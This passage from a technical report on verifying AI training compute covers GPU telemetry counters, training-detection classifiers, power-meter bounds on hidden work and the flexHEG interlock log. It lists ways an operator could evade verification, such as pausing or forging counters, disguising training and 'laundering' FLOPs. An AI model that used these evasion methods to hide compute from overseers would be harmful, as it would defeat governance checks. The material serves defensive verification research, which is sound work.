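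The omission is much more serious for scientific computing. *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data* (Cankur, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) covers 75,703 jobs on Perlmutter, an American supercomputer with A100 GPUs. OFU would miss nearly all the floating-point work in 44% of those jobs, because the only floating-point units in significant use were the double-precision ones outside the tensor cores.

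Cankur and colleagues instead estimate the rate for each type of arithmetic unit by multiplying its activity by its peak rate. This covers more of the chip but is less exact. The counter for the 32-bit units also counts integer operations, so a program that mostly calculates memory addresses could appear to be doing floating-point arithmetic.

### The cost of a detailed count

A profiler can avoid much of this guesswork. NVIDIA's Nsight Compute, for example, counts the operations in each kernel by number format. Pedersen and colleagues used it to measure the padding in their tests.

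The drawback is that profiling slows the GPU's work. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) cites an overhead of 1,200–5,300% for WAVE, a method that uses Nsight Compute to identify which kind of model a GPU is running. With that overhead, a day's work would take 13 to 54 days. A verifier could profile a short sample, but profiling the whole training run of a large model would be too slow to be practical.

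Reading the counters behind OFU adds almost no overhead. NVIDIA's monitoring software reads them every second by default and can do so every tenth of a second. The counters are less useful for finding out why a chip is idle. In one training job on 256 H100s, OFU was unexpectedly low, and the engineers needed a profiler to discover that someone had left a debugging option on. Turning it off raised OFU by a factor of 2.5.

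### Who reads the counters

All these results assume that nobody has altered the readings. This assumption is reasonable when a company is monitoring its own chips, but not when an operator might want to hide something from a verifier. The monitoring software runs on the operator's machines and needs administrator privileges to read the counters.

The operator can also switch the readings off. NVIDIA's guide explains how to pause collection, and the software then returns blank values for the whole machine until someone resumes collection. A gap in the record doesn't prove cheating, because an operator may have paused collection to run NVIDIA's profilers, which need the same counters. A verifier would therefore need a rule for how many FLOPs to assume during each gap, and the cautious choice is to assume the chip ran at its peak rate.

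NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence service already collects both readings that OFU requires. Customers choose whether to install the program that sends the data, which NVIDIA describes as "customer managed". The program has public source code, and NVIDIA says it cannot change the machine's settings. These features should reassure a customer who worries about giving NVIDIA too much access, but a verifier worries instead that the customer might change the data before sending it.

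The service can also check that a GPU is running approved firmware, the low-level software that controls the chip. Converge Digest reports that this check works on NVIDIA's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips but not on the H100's generation. Passing the check is useful evidence that the chip reports its numbers correctly, but it does not prevent the operator's software from changing them afterward.

Rahman and Tajdari list three things that a trustworthy system would need:

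- **A protected way to read the counters.** The monitor has to get the values from a source that the operator's software cannot alter, such as verified firmware on the GPU.
- **A signed connection to the verifier.** A key built into the hardware would sign each reading. Each message would also contain a number that the system uses only once, so that the operator could not send old readings again.
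- **Verified monitoring software.** The machine has to prove that it is running the agreed program and not a modified version.

The H100 has some of the parts, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026): keys fused into the chip during manufacturing, a startup process that accepts only signed firmware, and signed reports that another processor can check. These are part of the chip's confidential computing mode, which protects a program and its data from the owner of the machine. But the paper notes that current versions of this mode do not support work spread over several GPUs, so they suit checks on a single chip better than checks on a large training run.

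In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) doubt that this mode would stop a well-funded operator. They point out that a privileged user can reset, forge or suppress the counters on today's GPUs, and that researchers have broken confidential computing at low cost. NVIDIA excludes advanced physical attacks from the threats the mode is meant to withstand.

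A monitor on the links could partly check the counters that the chip reports. NVIDIA's software reports the bytes that each GPU sends and receives over PCIe and NVLink, and a verifier could compare these with the monitor's independent count. A mismatch would be strong evidence of tampering, but a match would be much weaker evidence of accurate reporting, because an operator could report the bytes truthfully and forge only the tensor activity.

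### Telling training from other work

An honestly reported FLOP count does not show what the operations were for, so Rahman and Tajdari tested whether basic GPU readings can identify training, even when an operator tries to disguise it.

NVIDIA's estimate uses nine signals that its GPUs provide with no measurable overhead: how busy the GPU and its memory are, the amount of memory in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and the bytes that the GPU sends and receives over PCIe. The signals don't include tensor activity. NVIDIA recorded them once a second during 1,404 runs, about 117 GPU-hours, on nine types of GPU ranging from a laptop chip to the B200. The runs included training, inference, scientific computing, cryptocurrency mining and video rendering.

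For each 30-second window, a program calculated 166 statistics, such as averages, trends and repeating patterns. A random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees, then classified the window as training or something else. It was right 98.2% of the time on runs that were not used to build it.

This is a good result, but the remaining errors would matter in a large data centre. The classifier labelled about 3% of the other work as training. At that rate, a site with 100,000 GPUs that only served users would have about 3,000 GPUs wrongly labelled as training at any time. Rahman and Tajdari note that a verifier can adjust the threshold to get fewer false alarms, but would then miss more training.

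The classifier relies heavily on how the signals change over time because a single ratio is not enough. Rahman and Tajdari measured the arithmetic intensity (FLOPs per byte) of 286 non-training workloads on an H100, using traffic to the chip's own memory (HBM). For 35.3% of them, the intensity was in the same range as for training. Training and inference would therefore be hard to tell apart by this ratio alone, even with a monitor on the HBM bus.

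Detecting disguised training is harder. Over five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari designed new disguises and retrained the classifier to recognise them. The table shows how often the classifier detected each broad class of disguise, first when trained only on undisguised work, and then when trained on other disguises but not the one being tested.

| Class of disguise | Trained only on undisguised work | Trained on other disguises |
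|---|---|---|
| Changes to how busy the GPU is | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| Lower memory use or imitation of other work | 0–91% | 80–100% |
| Training presented as inference | 52–60% | 87–100% |
| Combined methods on one GPU | 19–100% | 98–100% |
| Methods that use several GPUs | 72–100% | over 99% |
| Methods based on knowledge of the classifier | not tested | 43–87% |

The classifier detected a disguise every time once it had seen examples of it. New disguises are harder to detect, and for these the low end of each range matters more than the average, because an operator would choose the disguise that works best. Rahman and Tajdari regard the last row as a disaster scenario, since the operator would need a copy of the verifier's classifier.

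They argue that energy use gives the verifier an advantage in the long run, because training on a given number of tokens takes roughly three times as much energy as inference, due to the backward pass. But a GPU can draw the same power while training on fewer tokens, so a verifier relying on this difference would also need to know how many tokens the GPU processed.

The high detection rates for several GPUs are also less certain than they look. Rahman and Tajdari attribute them partly to distinctive traffic over NVLink, but PCIe traffic is the only link traffic among the nine signals, so the classifier could have detected NVLink activity only through its effect on other readings. They tested at most eight GPUs, all in one machine, and did not test disguises that rewrite the GPU's own kernels.

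*Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?* reports a similar result using power readings from one GPU. A program that had learned only from Llama training runs also recognised the training of Qwen, another family of language models. It clearly distinguished the training of both families from inference and from the training of an image-recognition model, but BERT, an older kind of language model, fell close to the boundary.

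A classifier like this could complement OFU by showing which of a chip's FLOPs went into training. It would not match the legal definitions exactly, because the EU counts the generation of synthetic training data, which would look like ordinary inference.

### Measuring without trusted counters

Monfared and colleagues assume that the verifier can trust neither the GPU nor the computer that controls it. The verifier sends the GPU a problem and measures how long the answer takes, instead of reading counters. A GPU that is busy with something else should answer more slowly.

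They tested four kinds of problem on an H100 or on the older, smaller T4:

- **A search for a rare number.** The GPU tries inputs to a hash function until it finds one that gives a sufficiently small result. Each attempt also uses a set amount of memory.
- **A series of steps that cannot run in parallel.** The GPU repeatedly squares a large number, and each step depends on the one before. The time this takes is much more predictable than the time for a search.
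- **A matrix product.** This occupies the tensor cores.
- **A memory test.** The GPU stores a large block of random data and later has to calculate a hash that depends on it.

The matrix product is closest to a measure of FLOPs. On the H100, Monfared and colleagues used matrices with 32,768 rows, so each product takes 7 × 10¹³ FLOPs and about 0.07 seconds at the chip's peak BF16 rate. To check that *AB* = *C*, the verifier picks a random vector *x*, calculates *A*(*Bx*) and *Cx*, and compares the results. Five such checks take about 2,000 times less arithmetic than the product.

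The answers took longer when a language model was running on the same GPU, and larger models caused longer delays. In principle, this limits hidden work, because a GPU that returns one product after another at full speed has no capacity left for anything else. But an honest operator couldn't use the GPU for other work either. In a ten-minute test, sending problems continuously used extra power and noticeably slowed the language models.

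The memory test interferes much less because the verifier runs it only occasionally, at random times. Monfared and colleagues stored 60 GB of random data in an H100's memory. When they moved the data to the host computer instead, the answer to the verifier took over 350 milliseconds longer, which was easy to detect. A model with 72 billion parameters did not fit in memory alongside the data, so part of the data had to move to the host, and this could be detected from the delay.

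This test limits the memory available to hidden work more than the number of FLOPs it can use. With 60 GB occupied, an H100 has about 20 GB left, which is enough to hold a matrix with 50,000 rows and multiply by it repeatedly. The test also occupies most of the memory, which an honest operator might need to run a large model.

The verifier also cannot be sure which GPU responded. Monfared and colleagues add a fingerprint based on small rounding differences, but it identifies only the model of GPU, so another GPU of the same model could respond.

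They describe their measurements as indicators of activity and do not claim to prove what a GPU did. They have not set thresholds for calling an answer suspiciously slow, or measured how often that judgment would be wrong. Without those numbers, a verifier could use the method to notice that a supposedly idle GPU is busy, but could not convert the delay into a FLOP count with a known error.

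## Power measured on an NVIDIA A100

A verifier who does not trust the chip's own counters can measure the chip's power draw with a meter on the supply cable. The meter's readings never pass through the operator's software. Every operation uses some energy, so a verifier might be able to estimate the number of operations from the energy used. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) use measurements on A100s to calculate how much undeclared computation would be consistent with a power record.

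### Energy per operation

Their model has two parts:

power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead

The overhead is the power that the machine draws whether or not it computes, for example through leakage and cooling.

The energy per operation comes from the physics of switching. A chip's circuits act like tiny capacitors that charge or discharge when a bit changes, and the power this takes is *αCV*²*f*. Here *C* is the total capacitance, *α* the share of it that switches in each clock cycle, *V* the voltage and *f* the clock speed. A chip that performs *N* operations per cycle has a rate of *Nf*, so the energy per operation is

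*e* = *αCV*²/*N*.

The clock speed cancels out, although a faster clock usually needs a higher voltage. The share of circuits that switch depends on the numbers being multiplied, and *C*/*N* depends on the number format and on how far the data has to travel. The operator controls all of these factors, and a meter on the cable can't measure them separately.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham tested how much *e* varies by running matrix products with 2,048 rows on an A100 in every combination of five number formats, six patterns of input values and two memory arrangements. They divided the energy used by the number of operations. The results ranged from 0.786 picojoules (pJ, trillionths of a joule) per operation for 8-bit integers that were all zero to 19.5 pJ for 32-bit numbers chosen to flip as many bits as possible.

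Most of this 25-fold range came from the number format, which changed the energy by a factor of 13.5 with the other settings fixed. Input values changed it by a factor of 1.88. Fetching the matrices from HBM instead of the cache added only 4%, because a large matrix product uses each number many times. In FP16, a 16-bit format with the same peak rate as BF16, the range was 1.10 to 2.19 pJ.

Other researchers also found that input values affect power. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) describes a test in which an A100 multiplied double-precision matrices of the same size with random values and with fixed values. With random values, it drew 67% more power and ran about 4% slower. The original study, *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power* (2022), proposes bit flips as the explanation. A later study of several GPUs found differences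 of nearly 40%.

How far data travels would matter much more in work that uses each number only a few times. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (2026) uses H100 values of 0.52 pJ per FLOP in the tensor cores and 11.68 pJ per bit from HBM, or about 93 pJ per byte. A program that performs one FLOP per HBM byte, as standard attention did in the FlashAttention comparison, would therefore use about 94 pJ per FLOP, nearly all of it to move data. At ten FLOPs per byte, it would use about 10 pJ per FLOP.

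### Two limits on undeclared work

Kimpson, Baker and Graham assume that the meter is accurate and that the verifier has already confirmed the declared work, for example by re-execution. They define β as the largest number of undeclared operations that the power record cannot rule out, divided by the number the machine could perform at its peak rate in the declared format. If β is 0.5, an operator could have hidden up to half as many operations as the machine could perform at that rate.

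The first limit on hidden work is energy. The verifier has no reason for suspicion while the total stays below the most that the declared work could honestly have used. If the work actually used less, the difference could have powered something else. Dividing this spare energy by the lowest cost of a hidden operation gives

β_energy = [*h* × (*e*_max − *e*_min) + Δ*O*/*P*] / *e*_hidden.

Here *h* is the share of the machine's peak capacity that the declared work uses, and *e*_max and *e*_min are the highest and lowest energy per declared operation. Δ*O* is the uncertainty in the overhead, *P* is the peak rate in the declared format, and *e*_hidden is the lowest energy per hidden operation.

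The second limit is machine time. Hidden work has to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free:

β_time = (1 − *h*) × *γ*,

where *γ* is the peak rate in the hidden format divided by the peak rate in the declared one. An A100 can perform 624 trillion operations per second on 8-bit integers and 312 trillion in FP16, so *γ* is 2 if the declared work uses FP16 and the hidden work uses 8-bit integers. β can therefore exceed 1. The bound is the smaller of the two limits.

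### Measuring the overhead and the cost of added work

To estimate the overhead, Kimpson, Baker and Graham measured an A100's power in five idle states, from a card with no program loaded to one that had just finished heavy work. Readings ranged from 62.9 to 96.2 W. Allowing for a 5% meter error widens the range to 59.8–101.0 W, so Δ*O* is 41.2 W. *Optimizing CUDA like a Human* (2026) reports about 76.7 W for another idle A100, within this range.

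Measuring the energy used by a hidden operation required a different experiment, because dividing total energy by total operations includes part of the overhead in each operation's figure. A card that is already switched on uses the overhead energy anyway, so only the extra energy matters. Kimpson, Baker and Graham ran the same FP16 work in every 10-second window, added a varying number of extra matrix products, and left the card idle for the rest of the window. They then plotted energy against the number of added operations.

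For each number format, the points lay almost exactly on a straight line, with a slope of 0.53 pJ per operation for 8-bit integers and 0.77 pJ for FP16. The lower ends of the confidence intervals, 0.51 and 0.76 pJ, were used as cautious estimates. The added products multiplied only zeros, which takes the least energy.

### How much work could be hidden

Suppose an operator declares FP16 work that uses 42% of an A100's capacity, or 131 trillion operations per second. The verifier has confirmed the format but not the input values, so each operation could have used between 1.10 and 2.19 pJ. That range leaves 143 W unexplained, and the overhead adds 41 W, for a total of 184 W. At 0.51 pJ per operation, this is enough power for 361 trillion hidden operations per second, 1.16 times the card's FP16 peak.

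This is the worst case, β = 1.16. The table shows the two limits at other levels of declared work.

| Share of capacity declared | Energy limit | Machine-time limit | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.26 | 2.00 | 0.26 |
| 15% | 0.58 | 1.70 | 0.58 |
| 42% | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 60% | 1.54 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 100% | 2.39 | 0 | 0 |

Power measurements are most useful when the machine is supposed to be idle or lightly used. Above 42% utilisation, they add nothing to what the verifier already knows from the peak rate and the declaration. This is a drawback because well-run training jobs have utilisation close to 42%. Llama 3 405B's, for example, was 41%.

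If the hidden work has to use FP16, the worst case falls to 0.66, because each hidden operation uses more energy and the chip performs at most half as many per second. Kimpson, Baker and Graham consider this a reasonable assumption for an operator secretly training a frontier model, because they do not think pretraining in 8-bit integers is practical. The assumption also fits the EU's threshold, which, unlike California's, excludes integer operations.

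The 1.16 figure may be too pessimistic, because it combines the lowest energy for declared work, the lowest overhead and the lowest energy for hidden work, and perhaps no real program can achieve all three at once. To see how close an operator could come, Kimpson, Baker and Graham constructed pairs of runs with the same declared work and nearly the same total energy, where only one run in each pair included hidden work. With 21.6% of the card's capacity declared, the most hidden work that passed the energy test was 0.41 of capacity, compared with the 0.72 the formula allows. The true worst case is therefore at least 0.41, and at most 1.16 if the measured ranges are wide enough.

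The A100s were on a shared system that did not let the researchers set the clock speed, which stayed within about 3% throughout the tests of energy per operation. An operator who can change the clock speed would also change the voltage by doing so, which Kimpson, Baker and Graham estimate could alter the energy per operation by a factor of about 1.5. Including this effect would widen the FP16 range and raise the bound.

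### What it takes to reach 0.059

A verifier who knows more than the total energy can lower β. Each condition in the table also applies to the rows below it.

| Added condition | Quantity it changes | β |
|---|---|---|
| The declared work ran in FP16 | Range of energy per declared operation: 1.10–2.19 pJ | 1.16 |
| The verifier re-runs the declared work and measures its energy | Width of that range: from 1.09 to 0.05 pJ | 0.34 |
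| Hidden work costs at least as much as a tested transformer layer | Minimum energy per hidden operation: from 0.51 to 2.53 pJ | 0.071 |
| The card had a program and its data loaded throughout | Uncertainty in the overhead: from 41.2 to 31.3 W | 0.059 |

A verifier who repeats the declared work with the same inputs can measure how much energy it should have used. The remaining 0.05 pJ allows for differences between the verifier's hardware and the operator's. Measurements on three more A100s agreed to within 2–3%, but nobody has tested how well the result applies to another type of chip. If the difference were 0.2 pJ, β would be about 0.54.

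The verifier must also know the operator's clock speed. Otherwise, the possible difference in voltage brings β back to about 1, and re-running the work gains almost nothing. Kimpson, Baker and Graham suggest signed clock readings from the chip, a locked clock, or an antenna beside the rack, but say none of these is ready for use. The three lower values in the table therefore depend on a measurement no verifier can yet make.

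**Limiting the kind of hidden work.** Multiplying zeros takes little energy but is useless. Kimpson, Baker and Graham repeated the added-work experiment with a layer from Pythia-6.9B, an open language model, running mostly in 8-bit integers on real text. The two versions used 2.54 and 3.21 pJ per operation, about five or six times as much as multiplying zeros. Using the lower figure assumes that no useful hidden work takes less energy per operation, which tests of two versions of one layer cannot establish.

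By the same formula, this assumption alone would lower β from 1.16 to about 0.40 without any re-execution. Because such a large improvement would depend on one assumption, a verifier would want measurements on many more kinds of model before relying on it.

**Narrowing the overhead.** The lowest idle reading came from a card with no program loaded, but a working card always has a program loaded. Excluding such readings gives the final β of 0.059, about 70% of which still comes from uncertainty in the overhead. If the verifier could measure the overhead directly, β would fall to about 0.03.

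At their FP16 peak, 100,000 A100s could perform 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOPs a day. If β were the same for the whole site, hidden FP16 work at 0.66 of capacity would reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs in under six days. With re-execution, β is 0.23, and reaching the threshold would take about 16 days. But Kimpson, Baker and Graham do not give a bound for more than one accelerator, because an operator can choose how to spread the declared work among several accelerators.

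### Why the same method fails for bytes

Link traffic fits a similar equation:

traffic = bytes per operation × operations per second + other traffic

To put an upper limit on hidden work, a verifier would divide the unexplained bytes by the fewest bytes that a hidden operation can need. The smallest measured energy per operation is 0.51 pJ, but the smallest link traffic per operation is zero, because a chip can keep working on data it already holds. Link traffic therefore gives no finite limit, which leaves only the limit from machine time.

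The H100 that multiplied by a resident matrix all day moved only 17.2 GB over its links. But at 0.52 pJ per FLOP, its arithmetic alone would draw about 514 W, which a power meter would detect.

Energy measurements also give an upper bound without any declaration. Suppose an A100 draws an average of 200 W for a day. At least 59.8 W is overhead, and the remaining 140 W could power at most 2.4 × 10¹⁹ operations at 0.51 pJ each. This is 44% of the trivial upper bound for 8-bit integers, so the measurement more than halves the verifier's uncertainty. The bound is only as reliable as the 0.51 pJ figure, which is the lowest energy per operation found in one set of experiments, not a physical limit.

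However, energy does not give a useful lower bound on FLOPs. At 11.68 pJ per bit, an H100 reading its HBM at full speed would use about 313 W on memory traffic even if it performed no FLOPs. A high power reading therefore cannot prove that an operator exceeded a compute threshold.

### Accuracy with a cooperative operator

Energy is a much better guide to FLOPs when nobody is trying to hide anything. Liu, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Joule is FLOP*, modelled the energy use of matrix programs on NVIDIA's B200. When they assumed a fixed energy per FLOP, their energy predictions were off by 5.9% on average and 25% at most. Both errors are within the EU's 30% margin, although that margin applies to FLOP estimates, not energy predictions.

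A more detailed model reduced the average error to 0.69%, but it needs counts of events inside the chip, such as cache reads, so a verifier would again have to trust the chip's counters. Liu and colleagues also had to fit the model to each card, and they say it needs refitting when the input values follow a different pattern.

Better software changes the energy per FLOP too, but far less than it can change the FLOPs per link byte. Liu and colleagues cut the energy of one matrix product on a B200 by 5.6% compared with the best version in NVIDIA's library, mainly by moving less data. The chip was running at its 1,000 W power limit, so the saving made it run 5.2% faster. A power meter would have shown about 1,000 W for both programs.

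A further weakness of the A100 results is that Kimpson, Baker and Graham took their readings from the GPU's energy counter, not from an external meter. NVIDIA publishes no accuracy figure for this counter on the A100, so they used the 5% tolerance from its documentation for much older chips. Relying on the counter was acceptable in a laboratory, where nobody had a reason to falsify the readings, but a verifier would need to repeat the calibration with a separate meter.

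*Part-time Power Measurements* (Yang, Adámek and Armour, 2023) compared NVIDIA's built-in power readings with an external meter and found errors of about 5%. On the A100 and H100, the sensor measured power during only 25% of the running time, so it could miss large changes in between. It is not clear whether the energy counter has the same gap. *PowerSensor3* (2025) found that another NVIDIA GPU's averaged power reading was far too coarse to measure a single short program.

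A more accurate meter would hardly lower β. *Guidelines for the Quality Assessment of Energy-Aware NAS Benchmarks* (2025) measured a server with four H100s using an external meter with a stated error of 0.07% of the reading plus 0.04% of the measuring range. Even removing the 5% tolerance entirely would take only 7.9 W off the 41.2 W of overhead uncertainty and reduce the worst case from 1.16 to about 1.13. A meter on the power feed would also include cooling and power-supply losses, which could widen the uncertainty again.

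### Recognising what ran

The timing of a chip's power draw can help show what kind of work the chip is doing, but a total energy figure doesn't include it. Several studies in 2026 used this timing to recognise training, with much better results than the attempts to measure the amount of training.

For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the supply cables of one H200, a close relative of the H100. They recorded 930 five-second traces, at 10 million readings a second, while the chip ran 17 language models and 25 workloads unrelated to AI. A classifier labeled each trace as training, inference or something else, and was right 97% of the time on models it had not seen before.

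The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in power, absent during inference, when the chip updated the weights. This step depends mainly on memory bandwidth.

Gargiulo and Kulp also recorded 680 traces of training that they had disguised in four ways. They tested the classifier on each disguise after training it on the other three. It detected at least 99% of the traces for three of the disguises, but between 48% and 88% for the fourth. Adding a rule to detect the dip raised this to at least 98%, but they designed the rule after seeing the problem. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%.

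A classifier of this kind needs examples of training workloads. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead modelled only the permitted work. The model learned the current patterns of an H200 when it is idle, processing prompts or generating text, and flagged anything different.

Across 23.4 hours of recordings, the detector flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including disguised training. It also detected all 188 short episodes of training hidden within inference, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work, but the chip was idle for most of that time and ran inference for less than half an hour, so the false-alarm rate on a busy server could be much higher.

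The check depends on an honest and complete recording of the permitted work. When Kimpson left the idle state out of the recording, the monitor was in alarm for almost all of the chip's idle time, which a verifier would notice. A corrupt recording was more dangerous, because the monitor could miss training while appearing to work normally. Kimpson recommends testing the monitor regularly with known training that closely resembles the permitted work. The experiment used only one GPU and a model with 168 million parameters. An operator who serves many models would have to record them all.

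Putting a probe on every accelerator would also take a lot of work. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, ask whether one meter for a whole facility would be enough. The facility's power rises and falls with each training step because the GPUs pause to exchange data. Their method tracks this rhythm even if the rhythm gradually speeds up or slows down.

In simulations, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training in five-minute windows, with false alarms in 1% of the windows without a large training run. Two meter readings a second are enough, if each is averaged over no more than half a second. The strongest of the eight disguises tested hid training in up to 73% of windows. Over a full day, the method still caught 87% of runs disguised this way, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%. In a small real training experiment, the same disguise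 nearly doubled the compute needed to reach the same result.

These detection rates come entirely from simulated power data, in which most training steps lasted about 0.7 to 2 seconds. Some large runs have much slower steps, such as Llama 3 405B at about 6.2 seconds and DeepSeek-V3 at 19.9. Both would fall outside the range of rhythms the method searches, unless shorter cycles within each step were visible. Kimpson and colleagues note that a verifier could search for slower rhythms by analysing longer stretches of the record.

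A verifier also can't tell from a rhythm how many operations each step contains. Detecting the rhythm may be enough to start an inspection if an agreement bans training altogether, but if the agreement permits training below a compute threshold, the verifier still has to find out how large the run is. The total energy only weakly constrains the run's size.

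## The flexHEG proposal: a running count carried over the links

Counters and power meters measure one chip or one building at a time, so someone has to decide which counts belong to which model, and an operator may want to leave some out. For example, Petrie and Aarne imagine a developer who reports the stages of one large training run as several unrelated runs.

The flexHEG proposal is to send a log along with the data. Each accelerator's guarantee processor keeps a list of every accelerator whose work could have influenced the data it holds, with a FLOP count for each, and sends this list ahead of anything it transmits.

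### The interlock

The log is complete only if no data can reach an accelerator by another route. Petrie and Aarne therefore put the guarantee processor, or a buffer it can read, on the only path into and out of the sealed enclosure. They call a component in this position an interlock. An interlock does not need to know how the accelerator works internally, because it only has to inspect what crosses the boundary.

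The interlocks encrypt the data they send one another. Before a job starts, the operator declares which devices will communicate. Each interlock then generates a random key for its outgoing data and sends that key, encrypted, to the approved recipients. Other devices can't read the data, and a recipient can check that a log came from another interlock and that nobody altered it on the way.

All of a sender's recipients share the same key, so an operator who breaks into one interlock could forge logs from every device that sends data to it. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each interlock occasionally sign a summary of its past messages with a private key that it never shares.

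### How the log works

The count proceeds as follows:

1. The operator turns each accelerator off for long enough to erase its memory, then turns it on again.
2. The interlock creates a new session ID and sets the FLOP count for that session to zero.
3. While the accelerator works, the interlock keeps its local count up to date.
4. Before sending data to another accelerator, the interlock sends its whole log, which lists every source and its count.
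5. The receiving interlock adds any new sources to its own log. If a source is already there, it keeps the higher of the two counts.

Without the power cycle, an accelerator could start a session with the results of earlier work in its memory and a count of zero.

Petrie and Aarne use a small example to explain why the log needs a separate entry for each source. Accelerator A performs 2,000 FLOPs and sends the result to B, which performs another 1,000 and sends its own result back.

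| | Single running total | Log with separate sources |
|---|---|---|
| A finishes its work | 2,000 | A: 2,000 |
| B finishes its work | 3,000 | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 |
| A receives B's result | 5,000 | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 |

With a single total, A adds B's 3,000 to its own 2,000 and counts its own work twice, because B's figure already includes it. With separate entries, A finds its own session in B's log, keeps the figure of 2,000 and gets the correct total of 3,000. If two counts for the same session differ, keeping the higher one is safe. A session's count can only rise, so the higher count is more recent and includes the operations in the lower one.

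In training, a single total would soon be far too high. Suppose two accelerators each perform 1,000 FLOPs, exchange results, and repeat this ten times. The true total is 20,000, but if each adds the other's total to its own after every exchange, both end up with more than 2 million.

Each log entry takes up 16 bytes for the session ID and 12 for the count. Eight bytes would be too few for the count, because an H100 running at its BF16 peak would exceed the largest number they can hold in about five hours. A log with a million sources takes up about 28 MB, which Petrie and Aarne round to 30 MB. They consider this insignificant next to the gigabytes that accelerators typically exchange.

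The log would add little traffic in a cluster like the one that trained Llama 3 405B, where a log of 16,384 sources would be less than half a megabyte. In the usual method for tensor parallelism, the GPUs would pass one another pieces of about 34 MB, so the log would add a little over 1%. But if a million accelerators exchanged pieces of the same size, the log would add more than 80%. Petrie and Aarne suggest that intermediate devices could summarise groups of accelerators. Several accelerators could also share one enclosure and one interlock, so the traffic between them would not carry the log.

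Restarts also add entries to the log. Meta's run had 466 interruptions in 54 days. If every accelerator had started a new session each time, the log would have grown to about 7.6 million sources, or 214 MB. The operator could merge old entries into a single figure, but then the interlocks could no longer detect overlaps between that figure and other logs.

The total is the number of FLOPs that could have influenced a result, which may be more than the number that did. For example, if an accelerator serves users for a day and then joins a training run without a power cycle, the whole day's work goes into the log for that run. The total can also be too low, because it may omit work that led to no message, such as failed attempts to write synthetic training data.

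Interlocks could enforce a limit as well as measure compliance with it. In *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) suggest that a device could refuse to combine results from other accelerators if the total would exceed a threshold. They also suggest that a state could prove that a particular set of devices had never trained a model above the threshold.

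### Output that changes while it is being sent

An accelerator may still be computing the end of a message while it sends the beginning, so the log at the front would be out of date by the time the last byte left. To allow for this, the interlock adds a margin to the local count in advance. If the accelerator uses up the margin before the message ends, the interlock stops the transmission. It can also hold back incoming data until the message is complete, so that the new data can't influence the rest of the message.

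The margin causes only a small error. Even a full second of work at an H100's BF16 peak is about 10¹⁵ FLOPs, or 1.6 × 10¹⁹ across 16,384 accelerators, which is less than a millionth of the compute used to train Llama 3 405B. The error also doesn't accumulate across messages, because recipients keep the highest count for each source rather than adding successive counts.

### Data from outside the cluster

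An operator could try to hide earlier computation by exporting a partly trained model and then importing it again as ordinary data. Petrie and Aarne call this "FLOP 'laundering'" and describe three ways to limit it.

For an **audited explanation**, the interlock hashes the incoming data and records the hash and the amount of data in the log. An auditor inspects the same data, for instance by checking random samples to confirm that people wrote it, and signs a matching hash.

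**A delay.** The operator has to show that the data existed some time ago, for example by pointing to its hash in a public blockchain. Suppose that the limit for one run is 10²⁶ FLOPs and the delay is three months. Petrie and Aarne estimate that reaching 10²⁷ in stages would take at least 30 months. (Ten stages need only nine waits, so the minimum is really 27 months plus the computing time.)

The interlock accepts a little unexplained data but records the amount, so that the operator can't bring in a large file piece by piece.

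Petrie and Aarne think a delay of a few seconds might be enough to stop an operator from secretly combining two clusters that run at the same time. The delay would work against ordinary training, which exchanges data at every step, but would do little against DiLoCo. With 500 local steps of 6.2 seconds each, the clusters would synchronise only every 52 minutes, so a few extra seconds would barely slow the training.

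The proposal would then rely mainly on the allowance, which would have to be very small because a compressed DiLoCo run on a small model might exchange less than a gigabyte.

A small allowance also affects honest operators. A million average OpenRouter prompts contain about 22 GB of text. A company that wanted to train on recent conversations with its users would have to wait or get an auditor to approve the data.

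Synthetic training data is easier to account for if it comes from accelerators with interlocks. Exported data can carry a signed certificate with the detailed log. Another cluster can then include the operations used to generate the data in the model's total, as the EU asks in its guidance, without counting any of them twice.

### Where the local count comes from

The whole problem of measuring an accelerator's FLOPs lies in the third step of the procedure, where Petrie and Aarne assume that each interlock has an up-to-date count for its own accelerator. The traffic shows which computations could have contributed to a result, but not how many operations each involved. If every local count is 20% too low, the total for the model is also 20% too low.

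An interlock could always enter the trivial upper bound, using the time since the power cycle. In their 2024 report, Petrie and colleagues point out that the guarantee processor can at least rely on its own clock. For a run with Llama 3 405B's utilisation, the bound would be about two and a half times the true total. This bound is loose, but it would apply to the right set of chips, which a verifier could not otherwise identify without trusting the operator.

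A better estimate could come from performance counters, kernel code or power draw. Counters were accurate to within about two percentage points of utilisation in NVIDIA's 16-bit tests, but the interlock would have to accept their readings from the accelerator, which it is supposed to treat as a black box. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates existing counters as the cheapest option and the weakest against an adversary, because NVIDIA designed them for debugging.

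A power meter inside the enclosure would not depend on the accelerator's own reports. But in the A100 measurements, a verifier with only the power record and the declared work could not rule out hidden work of up to 1.16 times the chip's peak. Petrie and Aarne recommend combining several sources, so that an operator would have to falsify all of them consistently.

### Counting from kernel code

Reading the host link's traffic gives more useful information than counting its bytes. When a program starts, the CPU copies the program's compiled kernels into the accelerator's memory. To run a kernel, the CPU sends a short command containing the kernel's identity, the number of parallel threads to start, and the arguments, which usually include memory addresses and array sizes.

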